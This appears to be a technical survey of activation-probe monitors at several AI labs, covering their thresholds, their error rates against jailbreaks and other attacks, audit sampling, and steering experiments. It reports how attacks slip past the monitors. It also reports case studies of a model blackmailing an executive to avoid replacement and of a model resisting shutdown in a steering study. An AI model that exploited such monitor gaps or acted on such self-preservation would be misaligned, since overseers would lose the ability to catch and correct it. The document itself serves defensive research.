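Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI have each described an activation monitor run on, or built for, real traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI use the probe as the first stage of a cascade, Reflection AI acts on its score alone, and Google DeepMind tested both arrangements. The arrangement affects the threshold more than the probe's design does, because a first-stage alert uses only a little computation, while an alert that is acted on directly can end a user's session.

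### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Research by Kramár and colleagues informed those probes, but the error rates they published come from research probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The research probes read only the prompt, at one layer in the middle of the model. When a score passes the threshold, the system can apply a "misuse mitigation" instead of answering normally. The researchers do not specify the mitigation, and their main results do not include the thresholds or error rates of the live probes.

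For each research probe, they chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, using the weights discussed earlier. They also trained every design 100 times from different random starting values (seeds) and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted test error by only 0.8 percentage points on average across designs, and by 0.3 points for the median design. Switching from a linear probe that averages its scores to the best design lowered the error much more, from 6.4% to 2.5%.

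The researchers used the same validation data to choose both the seed and the threshold, so they report errors on separate test data. The ordinary prompts in the validation data had nothing to do with coding, while the short ordinary prompts in the test data were all about coding. The results below therefore show how the thresholds perform on unfamiliar traffic. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for improving programs, designed the second probe, and the last column gives results for a text monitor.

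| Test data | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve's probe | Averaging linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.23% | 1.72% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 5.4% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 32.1% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
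| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 11.3% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 27.6% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.53% | 6.18% | 2.04% |

At a single threshold, the selected probe misses from 2% to 42% of attacks, depending on the type of attack. Its weighted error of 2.64% does not reflect this range because ordinary traffic is weighted so heavily. The ranking of the best probes is also uncertain. When the researchers resampled their 100 seeds, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's in 51% of comparisons. They did not choose another probe with a lower test error than the selected one because its results varied too much.

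Choosing thresholds on short prompts can also miss large differences between monitors on long ones. Two versions of one design, each with 20 attention heads, combined token scores differently. The first averaged scores over ten-token windows before taking the maximum, and it flagged 0.5% of short ordinary prompts and 1.0% of long ones. The second took the maximum over single tokens, and it flagged 0.4% of the short prompts and 6.5% of the long ones.

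The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned only a verdict, so it had no threshold to adjust. The researchers could change only its instructions, and eight alternative prompts made no significant difference. Combining Flash with the probe in a cascade that passed 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which means passing on roughly 2% of prompts if they are of average length.

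Past a certain point, however, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because Flash's classification replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. The error bars for most of these cascades overlap, so the exact optimum is uncertain. The 8% also comes from research data with a large share of attacks, so it does not predict how much traffic a live cascade would pass on.

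### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system looks for exchanges that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer, for both the prompt and the reply, and smooths its scores with an exponential moving average. If the smoothed score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

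final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

These are raw scores, taken before the function that maps them to the range from 0 to 1. The final score determines whether the system refuses.

Here the probe's score keeps more than half of the weight in the final score, whereas in the cascades described earlier the second model's verdict replaced the probe's. Suppose the final threshold is 0, the probe gives a score of 4 and the text classifier gives −3. The final score is (0.55 × 4) + (0.45 × −3) = 0.85, so the system refuses an exchange that the text classifier alone would have allowed. Because the probe's score counts toward the final score, retraining the probe could require changes to both thresholds.

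From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the system on production traffic in a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores real requests without acting on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier and that the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. At a million queries a day, the text classifier would run 55,000 times and the system would refuse 500 queries, fewer than one in 100 of those the probe passed on. The false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, and it may be lower because some of the refusals are presumably justified.

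The paper's main text reports how much traffic the production probe passes on, but no rule for choosing its threshold. Cost is one plausible consideration, because that share almost entirely determines how much computation the system uses. In an earlier Anthropic cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second. It read everything and passed on about 10%, so the average cost per exchange was

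1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 runs of the second stage

A probe uses almost no compute, so passing on 5.5% of traffic uses the compute of about 0.055 runs, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction. If a lower threshold passed on 11% of traffic, the reduction would be only fourfold.

Anthropic does state the rule for several earlier systems. It set their thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier. Two of these systems refused a smaller share of production queries, 0.073% and 0.038%. The two guarded different Claude models, so differences between their users may explain why their rates differ. In the jailbreak study in the previous section, by contrast, thresholds set on public instructions flagged far too many real prompts. Public data can therefore overstate or understate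 how often a monitor will flag real traffic.

A threshold set for a 0.1% alert rate on general conversation may also produce a different rate on specialists' requests. When Anthropic calibrated a probe and its text classifiers to the same rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers. If such requests are rare in WildChat, they hardly affect the threshold. The second stage should remove at least some of these false alerts.

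Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate of its first published system. However, the two-stage cascade without a probe refused only 0.036% of production queries, so the probe's clearest benefit is lower cost.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system by looking for a single method that would extract answers to eight questions about these weapons. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious method, meaning one that extracted answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. That is 0.005 serious methods per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the two-stage cascade without a probe and 0.019 for the previous generation.

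These counts are too small to show that the new system is stronger. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would uncover an average of 1.7 such methods, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even for a system as weak as the previous generation, that chance would be about 12%. This assumes that discoveries are independent, which is generous to the new system because attackers build on their own earlier attempts. The tests still suggest that Anthropic cut the cost without an obvious loss of protection.

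### OpenAI's internal monitoring

The OpenAI cascade described earlier monitors the company's own AI agents for misalignment and unauthorised behaviour, so that staff can intervene before an incident grows. OpenAI calls the cascade's probes "Layer 0", and their threshold determines only which activity the next layer examines, not whether anyone interrupts the agent.

OpenAI has also developed probes to detect misuse by users. Alfano and colleagues describe each as a small nonlinear network followed by attention with learned queries and a decay, trained with one label per conversation turn. These may not be the same probes that monitor internal agents.

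In its October 2026 account, OpenAI says it tests the internal system by running the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, asking red-teamers to evade them, and auditing current internal traffic. Tests on recorded incidents can show whether the monitors would catch a known problem again. Audits can also show how much the monitors are missing now, but only if the audits include activity that raised no alert.

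#### Estimating misses from a random sample

An operator can send a random share q of unflagged conversations to the next stage as if the probe had flagged them. If the sample contains k harmful conversations, the estimated number of misses is

k/q, with a standard error of about √(k(1 − q))/q

With a 5% sample, each harmful conversation found stands for about 20, because it had a 1 in 20 chance of selection.

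In the hypothetical service with a million conversations a day, a probe with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate catches 75 of the 100 harmful conversations and misses 25. A 5% sample of the unflagged conversations contains about 49,500 a day. On average one or two of these are harmful, and on 28% of days none are. After 30 days, the operator has found about 38 misses and estimates that there were about 750 in total, give or take 120. The probe caught 2,250 harmful conversations in that time, so its estimated detection rate is between about 70% and 81%.

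Finding no misses in a 5% sample of conversations is weak evidence that the probe missed none. If the probe missed M conversations, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95ᴹ, which falls below 5% only when M reaches 59. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the probe missed fewer than 59.

Audits also help the operator set the threshold, because every miss they find has a known score. In the example, about 14 of the 38 misses would score between 2 and 2.33, so lowering the threshold to 2 would catch an estimated 280 more harmful conversations a month. It would also add almost 13,000 false alerts a day, or about 1,400 for each additional harmful conversation caught. The operator should therefore lower the threshold only if a miss is at least that many times as bad as a false alert.

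Errors at the reviewing stage can distort the estimate. If the reviewer detects only half of the harmful conversations in the sample, the estimate will be half the true number. False alerts distort it far more. A reviewer that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would flag about 50 of the 49,500 sampled each day, compared with one or two real misses. If each false alert were counted as 20 misses, the probe would appear to miss about 1,000 conversations a day instead of 25. Someone therefore has to confirm each flagged conversation before the operator multiplies the count by 20.

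Workload is another problem, because the probe sends about 10,000 conversations a day to the next stage and the audit would send almost five times as many. The operator could instead sample more heavily just below the threshold, where most of a good probe's misses fall. For about the same workload, they could review 30% of unflagged conversations with scores above 1 and 0.6% of the rest, and would find about seven misses a day. Each miss found in the first group would represent about 3 conversations, and each one in the second about 167.

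That plan would be poor at finding a new attack that the probe scores as completely harmless. Such attacks might score well below 1 on average, where the operator now reviews only one conversation in 167. A uniform sample finds fewer misses in total but is equally likely to find each one, whatever its score. It is better suited to an operator worried about unknown attacks than to one who wants to adjust the threshold.

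### Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI built its probe to detect cyber misuse in long agent sessions. The probe reads the activations of the company's Beam model at each token of the user's requests and of the model's reasoning, replies and tool calls. Alfano and colleagues integrated it into vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models at scale. They report results from benchmarks and replayed attacks but none from live operation, so the probe is best described as built for production.

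Harmless requests and harmless replies have different score distributions, so the probe has a separate threshold for each. Alfano and colleagues set the two thresholds in two steps:

1. They divided sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. They then found a reference threshold r for requests and another, a, for replies, each of which flagged 1% or 5% of harmless passages.
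2. They added the same number, δ, to both thresholds and adjusted it until at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions contained any flagged passage.

The second step reduces the choice of two numbers to a choice of one, δ. A session's margin is the largest amount by which any request's score exceeds r or any reply's score exceeds a. The monitor flags the session if its margin is greater than δ, so the operator can find δ by ranking the margins of harmless sessions, as they would rank the scores of a monitor with a single threshold. The validation data contained 3,846 harmless sessions, so a 5% limit allows 192 of them to exceed δ.

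This is the plain quantile method, which leaves about an even chance that the true false-positive rate is above the limit. The rate on new test sessions was 5.44%, and chance could explain the excess over 5%. To give 95% confidence that the true rate is within the 5% limit, δ would have to be roughly the 170th-highest margin, which would lower the average false-positive rate to 4.4%. With this many sessions, that change would reduce detection only slightly.

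At the 5% setting, δ appears to have been negative, even though sessions in the test data averaged about 19 labelled passages, and having more chances for a false alert would tend to make δ positive. The final thresholds flagged 10.8% of all harmless passages in the test data, more than twice the 5% at which the reference thresholds started. Most of those passages were in sessions that also contained misuse. Such passages raise the reference thresholds in the first step, but the second step excludes them because it counts only sessions without any misuse. An operator who stopped after the first step would have had higher thresholds and caught less misuse than the session limit allowed.

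The common offset keeps the difference between the request and reply thresholds fixed. This is convenient, but it may not catch the most misuse. The probe detects harmful requests more often than harmful replies, although the gap narrows at the 5% setting. A company that cares most about stopping harmful replies might prefer a lower threshold for replies and a higher one for requests.

#### How the thresholds did elsewhere

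At the 5% false-positive setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test sessions. When Alfano and colleagues applied the same thresholds to ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56%. A probe with a different design, calibrated to the same 5% limit, flagged 1.62%. Two monitors with equal false-positive rates on validation data can therefore have flag rates that differ about threefold in ordinary use, so an operator has to measure both on the traffic they will monitor.

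The probe did less well on single requests. It flagged 2.0% of 750 harmless cybersecurity questions at the 1% setting and 5.7% at the 5% setting. These rates exceeded the limits even though the limits apply to whole sessions and a single question offers only one chance for a false alert, probably because the questions resemble attacks. A text monitor based on Kimi K3 flagged only 0.13% and 2.9% of the same questions, but at the stricter setting it also caught fewer of the harmful requests (57.6%, compared with 67.6% for the probe). The text monitors ranked these isolated requests slightly better than the probe did, as measured by partial AUROC up to a 10% false-positive rate.

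The researchers also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the company Gray Swan, that had succeeded against Beam. The probe cut the share of all Shade's attempts that succeeded without being flagged by the end of the model's turn from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, a persistent attacker needs only one success, and at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours that Shade pursued, down from 77 without the probe. Shade also could not learn from the probe's alerts, whereas real attackers could adjust their prompts until the alerts stopped.

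All of the rates on test sessions depend on labels from a language model, which answered a fixed series of questions about each passage. If the label depended on the answer to an uncertain question, the researchers left the passage unlabelled and excluded it from training and evaluation. The rates therefore cover only cases that were clear to the labelling model. Live traffic also includes doubtful cases, so the probe would probably make more mistakes there. Alfano and colleagues also found real deployment sessions harder than their synthetic ones at the same thresholds.

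#### What an alert could do

Alfano and colleagues intend an alert to trigger an intervention, such as steering the model towards a safe response. In their speed tests, the probe scored each token before the user received it, so an operator could withhold flagged text. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a GPU with the model, this scoring step increased the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

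An alert about a request does not have to end the session. If the model refuses or offers harmless help, the score should fall back below the threshold, and the response can continue. A false alert on a request is therefore less disruptive than one that blocks everything after it. The false-positive limit ignores this difference, because a session counts as flagged however briefly its score was above the threshold.

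### Goodfire's monitors

Goodfire, which sells software for working with language models, also develops activation monitors, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a high score on a task. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a Goodfire researcher, has worked with colleagues on a misuse monitor that runs inside the software serving the model. Alfano and colleagues note that this integration is not openly available, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how such a monitor performs in use.

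### Comparing the systems

The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes the Google and Anthropic systems as sharing a basic design, in which a probe runs first and a language model handles doubtful cases. It calls activation probes a "deployed component" of safety systems at leading companies. The published figures need more careful reading because each comes from a different stage of testing.

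| | Gemini research probe | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Iris Cyber Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Cyber misuse | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyber misuse |
| Reads | Prompt only | Prompt and reply | Requests, reasoning, replies and tool calls |
| Threshold rule | Lowest weighted error on validation data | No published rule for the production probe, which passes on about 5.5% of traffic | At most 1% or 5% of harmless validation sessions flagged |
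| After an alert | Unspecified mitigation, or a second model in the cascade | Text classifier, then possible refusal | Intervention chosen by the operator |
| Share flagged | 0.7% of short coding prompts | 0.05% of production queries refused | 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions at the 5% setting |
| Status | Research that informed live Gemini probes | Shadow deployment on production traffic | Built for production |

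The shares in the table are measured in different units. Anthropic's 0.05% is per query, while the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 0.56% of coding sessions. If refusals were independent, a session of ten queries would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one refusal, so the apparent elevenfold difference could come entirely from the choice of alert unit. The similar per-session rates do not show that the two monitors perform equally well, because they target different kinds of misuse in different traffic.

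None of these companies' published threshold rules uses steering evidence. Google DeepMind minimised errors on labelled prompts, Anthropic matched a refusal rate on public conversations for its earlier systems, and Reflection AI ranked the scores of harmless sessions. Reflection AI mentions steering only as a possible response to an alert. The companies may have run unpublished steering experiments, and the rule behind Anthropic's production probe could include considerations the paper leaves out.

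## How steering curves are measured

A steering curve shows how often a behaviour appears at each steering strength. It is hard to compare with a monitor's threshold because the two rarely use the same units, and because strong steering can stop the model from writing sensible text.

### The basic experiment

1. Choose a direction v in activation space. The usual method takes the average activation over texts that show the behaviour and subtracts the average over texts that don't. The direction of a sparse autoencoder unit also works.
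2. During a run, replace the activation h at one or more layers with h + αv. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.
3. Generate answers to the same prompts at several values of α, including zero.
4. Ask a judge, usually another language model, whether each answer shows the behaviour and, separately, whether it is coherent.
5. Plot both results against α.

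Early versions of the method, from 2023, computed v from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Later studies average over many texts. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) built each direction from 500 responses that showed a concept, such as "evil", and 500 that did not. At every strength they sampled 384 answers, 32 to each of 12 prompts. If the answers were independent, the standard error of each point on the curve would be at most 2.6 percentage points. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the real error is probably larger.

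*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a judge to score coherence from 0 to 100. The judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent, so steering could damage a model's knowledge without lowering this score.

### Adding, clamping, ablating and patching

Adding αv is one of several ways to intervene. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in run A and 5 in run B.

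| Intervention | Run A | Run B | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 | 5 | 8 | The effect of a fixed increase from each run's own starting value |
| Clamping to 6 | 6 | 6 | How often the behaviour would occur if every run had this value |
| Ablating | 0 | 0 | How far the behaviour depends on the feature |
| Patching B's value into A | 5 | 5 (unchanged) | How much of the difference between the runs passes through the feature |

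If v has length 1, the feature's value is v·h, and clamping it to c means replacing h with h + (c − v·h)v. Ablation is the case c = 0, but zero may not be a neutral value. If the feature averages 4 in ordinary runs, ablation pushes it below normal, so some experimenters set it to its average instead.

Clamping gives the curve that is easiest to compare with an observational one, because both have the feature's value on the horizontal axis. Patching keeps the feature within its natural range by using only values the model has produced, but the patched value may never occur naturally with the rest of run A's activation.

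### Converting the strength into natural units

A value of α means little on its own because its effect depends on the length of v and on the model. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) traced curves for six models, and the highest strengths ranged from 13 to 4,096 across models.

Researchers scale the steering strength, α, to a reference value. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used the typical length of activations at the steered layer, so a strength of 0.4 adds a vector 40% as long as a typical activation. Templeton and colleagues used multiples of the feature's largest recorded value. Another possible unit is the feature's standard deviation over ordinary runs, which is the most useful for comparison with a monitor.

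Steering by a fraction of the activation's length can change one feature by a very large amount. An activation with 4,096 entries typically has a component along a random direction of 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length. A steering strength of 0.4 of the activation's length is about 26 times that. Activations often vary more along real feature directions than along random ones, so the experimenter has to measure the natural variation along the feature being steered.

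Suppose activations at some layer have a typical length of 100. In harmless sessions, the feature v·h has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 5, and a largest recorded value of 24.

| Strength (fraction of typical length) | Amount added | Standard deviations added | Feature's value in an average run | Multiple of largest recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 0.12 | 12 | 2.4 | 16 | 0.7 |
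| 0.30 | 30 | 6 | 34 | 1.4 |

If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate has its threshold at 4 + 2.33 × 5 = 15.7. Steering at a strength of 0.12 moves an average run just past this threshold. If the behaviour becomes common only at a strength of 0.30, the steering curve is still flat at the threshold and rises only at scores that ordinary sessions never reach. Plotting the curve on its original axis would not show this.

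The conversion needs another step if the monitor is a probe whose weights w point in a different direction from v. If the probe reads the steered layer, adding αv changes its score by α(w·v). At a later layer, the change depends on the computation in between, so the experimenter should record the probe's scores during the steered runs. Steering affects a probe at an earlier layer only through the text that the steered model writes.

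### The shape of a typical curve

A simple calculation explains why many curves start flat, rise and level off. Suppose that words expressing a concept compete with all other words to be the next token. Without steering, the concept's score is 5 below that of the alternatives, and each unit of α closes the gap by 1. The concept's probability is then

p = 1/(1 + e^(5 − α))

| Strength α | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
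|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the concept | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Each unit of steering strength changes the score by the same amount, but the probability changes quickly only in the middle of the curve. A steep rise therefore doesn't mean that the model has an internal switch at that strength. The position of the rise also depends on the prompt. If the concept's score started 8 behind instead of 5, the probability would reach 50% at α = 8.

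Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a more general version for a simplified model, in which the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve. Their measurements on eleven real models mostly agreed, but sometimes the most likely token became a punctuation mark and the text degenerated.

Steering breaks down at high strengths because the model rescales its final activation to a standard size before it produces a token. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than the prompt's contribution, so little but the steering direction remains after rescaling, and the output no longer depends on the question. At a strength of 200 along the "joy" direction, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the user had asked.

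Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, even at low strengths. In the simplified model, the added error grows with α² near zero, so doubling a small strength quadruples it.

When a judge rates complete answers, the plateau may be short or missing, because gibberish doesn't display the behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. The average score for the intended trait rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Some behaviours, mainly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering.

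*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering curves with other shapes. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, and stronger steering led to a new, stable pattern of behaviour. Increasing the steering strength along two other directions suppressed the model's usual action without replacing it with another.

Curves in which a model becomes unstable and then recovers at higher steering strengths are a problem for methods that search for one best strength. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at equal coherence by repeatedly halving the range of the strength α. The search moves to higher strengths if the text is more coherent than the target, and to lower ones otherwise. This works only if coherence declines steadily as α increases. Otherwise, coherence would need to be measured across the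 full range of α.

### Controls

A large enough push in any direction changes what a model does. To show that a particular feature matters, the experimenter also steers along random directions of the same length. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a small case study posted on the forum LessWrong, shows why this control and a separate measure of coherence are necessary. The model, Gemma 3 12B, plays an assistant that faces replacement and could blackmail an executive. The author steered it between "calm" and "desperate", with these results:

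| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering towards "desperate" appears to eliminate blackmail, but almost all of the text is nonsense. At the same strength, "calm" also eliminates blackmail but leaves most of the text coherent, while all four random directions make the text incoherent. The effect therefore depends on the direction as well as the strength of steering. The study has no random control at strength 1, where the calm result is cleanest. With only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the rise in blackmail from 67% to 80% could easily be chance, but the fall to 13% is probably too large to be.

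The 35B study also concludes that coherence depends on direction as well as size, but one of its comparisons is less convincing. The model stayed coherent at a strength of 3 along a vector of length 10.58 but became incoherent at the same strength along one of length 28.54. The second vector was 2.7 times as long, so size alone might explain the difference.

Including incoherent answers can also put the rise in a steering curve at the wrong strength. Pinto fitted S-shaped curves for ordinary chat and agent tasks and compared their midpoints, the strengths at which half of the change has occurred. For one direction in the model OLMo-2-7B, the measured effect in agent tasks was almost complete at a strength of 30 but had vanished by 43, after the text became incoherent. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37, where the effect was already falling, so the agent appeared to need far more steering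 than the chat model. Using the strength at which the effect first reached half its full size gave the opposite result, and Pinto excluded the case.

Leaving out incoherent answers can bias a steering curve, because the remaining answers may come from prompts that are unusually robust to steering. In one case that Pinto kept, as few as 8 of 200 prompts gave usable answers in both settings at some steering strengths. A curve should therefore show how many answers were used for each point.

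Experimenters also need to measure unrelated behaviours, because steering along a direction may affect more than the behaviour it is named after. They need to use several prompts because a single prompt may be unusually easy to steer.

### OpenAI's misaligned-persona features

Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in a narrow area, such as car-repair advice, leads it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They looked for the cause among 2.1 million sparse autoencoder units at the middle layer of GPT-4o.

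The researchers first selected the 1,000 units whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice. They steered the original model with each unit at a strength of 0.4 and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For these 40, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The ten most effective units included several for sarcasm and one they named "toxic persona", which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

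Steering along the toxic persona feature raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57% on a set of 44 test questions. Steering along the other nine features produced shares between 6% and 43%. The researchers chose these ten features for their strong effects, so the smallest shares may be partly due to chance, but a rise to 57% is far too large for chance to explain.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also reports steering in the opposite direction in models that training had made misaligned. This almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal advice. Shifting misalignment in both directions is better evidence of a causal role than an increase alone, because general damage to the model would not readily explain both effects.

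On a wider set of tests, steering with the toxic persona feature led to illegal recommendations in 54% of cases but no factual errors. Models trained on bad advice made factual errors in most cases, so steering with this feature alone does not reproduce all the effects of that training.

The published curves stop at the 10% incoherence limit. Misalignment in the original model was still increasing with strength at that point, so a stricter limit would have given a figure lower than 57%. OpenAI notes that answers at effective strengths are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly, and calls this kind of steering a "blunt instrument".

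### Persona vectors and emotion vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. The method then automatically obtains activations with and without the trait and subtracts one average from the other. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports tests on the open models Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in which steering with the "evil" vector produced unethical answers and steering with the "sycophancy" vector produced excessive flattery.

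In *PERSONA* (2026), raising the strength along a "nervous" vector from 0 to 2 increased the judge's score for nervousness by 83.8 points. It also increased the score for carelessness, whose vector correlates with the nervous one, by 15.4 points.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) used system prompts that specified different levels of a trait and compared those levels with the activations' scores along the persona vector in unsteered runs. The prompted level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. These figures measure how closely the score tracks the prompted level, which is not necessarily how closely it tracks the model's behaviour.

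Anthropic later combined observation and steering in one experiment, reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings. Without steering, activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

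The researchers then steered with emotion vectors while the model processed the names of half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half the time against an equal rival would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the unsteered correlation and the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85.

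This agreement concerns the direction and relative size of the effects. The experiment used a single steering strength, half the average activation length, so it gives only one point on each steering curve. It can't show whether the effect begins within the range of values seen in ordinary conversations.

### The smallest step that changes a shutdown answer

An experimenter can also look for the strength at which each answer changes. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, gave a small model descriptions of a shutdown and two options, KEEP (leave the process running) and STOP (accept the shutdown). The steering direction came from gradients, which measure how a small change in each entry of the activation would affect the gap between the two options' scores.

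A classifier first checked whether a prompt was about shutdown. If it was and the model's answer was KEEP, the system tried steps towards STOP of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the activation's length. It accepted the smallest step that changed the answer to STOP, provided the total probability of the two valid options stayed at 50% or more and fell by no more than two percentage points.

The method changed 2 of 39 eligible answers in the validation data and 2 of 84 in the held-out data. Across both sets, the cumulative share of changed answers is 0% up to the 5% step, 0.8% (1 of 123) at the 10% step and 3.3% (4 of 123) at the 20% step. The method changed none of the answers to control questions.

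These steps are larger than they sound. The model's activations have 1,024 entries, so a 20% step is about six times the typical component along a random direction. Each strength is also only an upper limit on the strength needed to change the answer, since an answer that changed at 20% might have changed at 11%.

All four changes occurred in questions where the model already chose STOP when the options were in the opposite order. The model was probably close to undecided on these questions, and steering in another direction might have had the same effect. There was no random-direction control, and Davaripour notes that a fair comparison would need the same number of attempts.

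### How much the effect varies between inputs

An average steering curve can hide opposite effects on different prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a Llama 2 chat model on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how far steering moved the score of the intended answer relative to the alternative. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the questions steering moved the scores the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

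Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when activations with and without the behaviour were clearly separated along the direction, but Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). The results may differ because Braun and colleagues compared the gap between the two groups with the spread within them, while Bas and Novak used only the size of the gap. The spread matters because a gap of 10 is large if the feature normally varies by 2 but small if it varies by 20.

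The effect of steering also depends on the setting. Pinto found that Gemma-3-12B reached half of the full effect in agent tasks at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 21% more strength in agent tasks than in chat. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering changed answers to a personality questionnaire, but the effect disappeared when the system prompt described an extroverted character.

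Even when steering shifts the model's answer in the intended direction on every prompt, the average curve may not look like the curve for any single prompt. If each answer flips abruptly, at strengths spread evenly from 1 to 5, the average curve rises smoothly over that range. At the midpoint, 3, half of the answers have flipped, but the answer in a particular conversation may flip at a strength far from 3.

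### The Jacobian lens

Running a steering experiment for every direction would take enormous computation. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead estimates the effect of small changes in all directions at once. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and here it records how much each entry of the final layer's activations would change if one entry of an earlier activation changed slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the definition as

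J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over prompts and over positions t′ at or after t

The average includes later positions because a change at one token can affect the tokens that follow. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an average over 1,000 prompts similar to training text. The result is one matrix, J, for each layer. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by U, the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a list of the words the activation makes more likely, now or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that the earlier layer already represents concepts the same way the last layer does.

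Adding a small αv to an activation changes the final activations by about αJv on average. The lens therefore estimates the initial slope of a steering curve that plots word scores against α. In the simplified calculation above, the score changed in proportion to α, so the initial slope predicts the whole curve. The later layers of a real model do not respond in proportion to large changes, so the slope cannot be used to predict where a plateau or breakdown begins.

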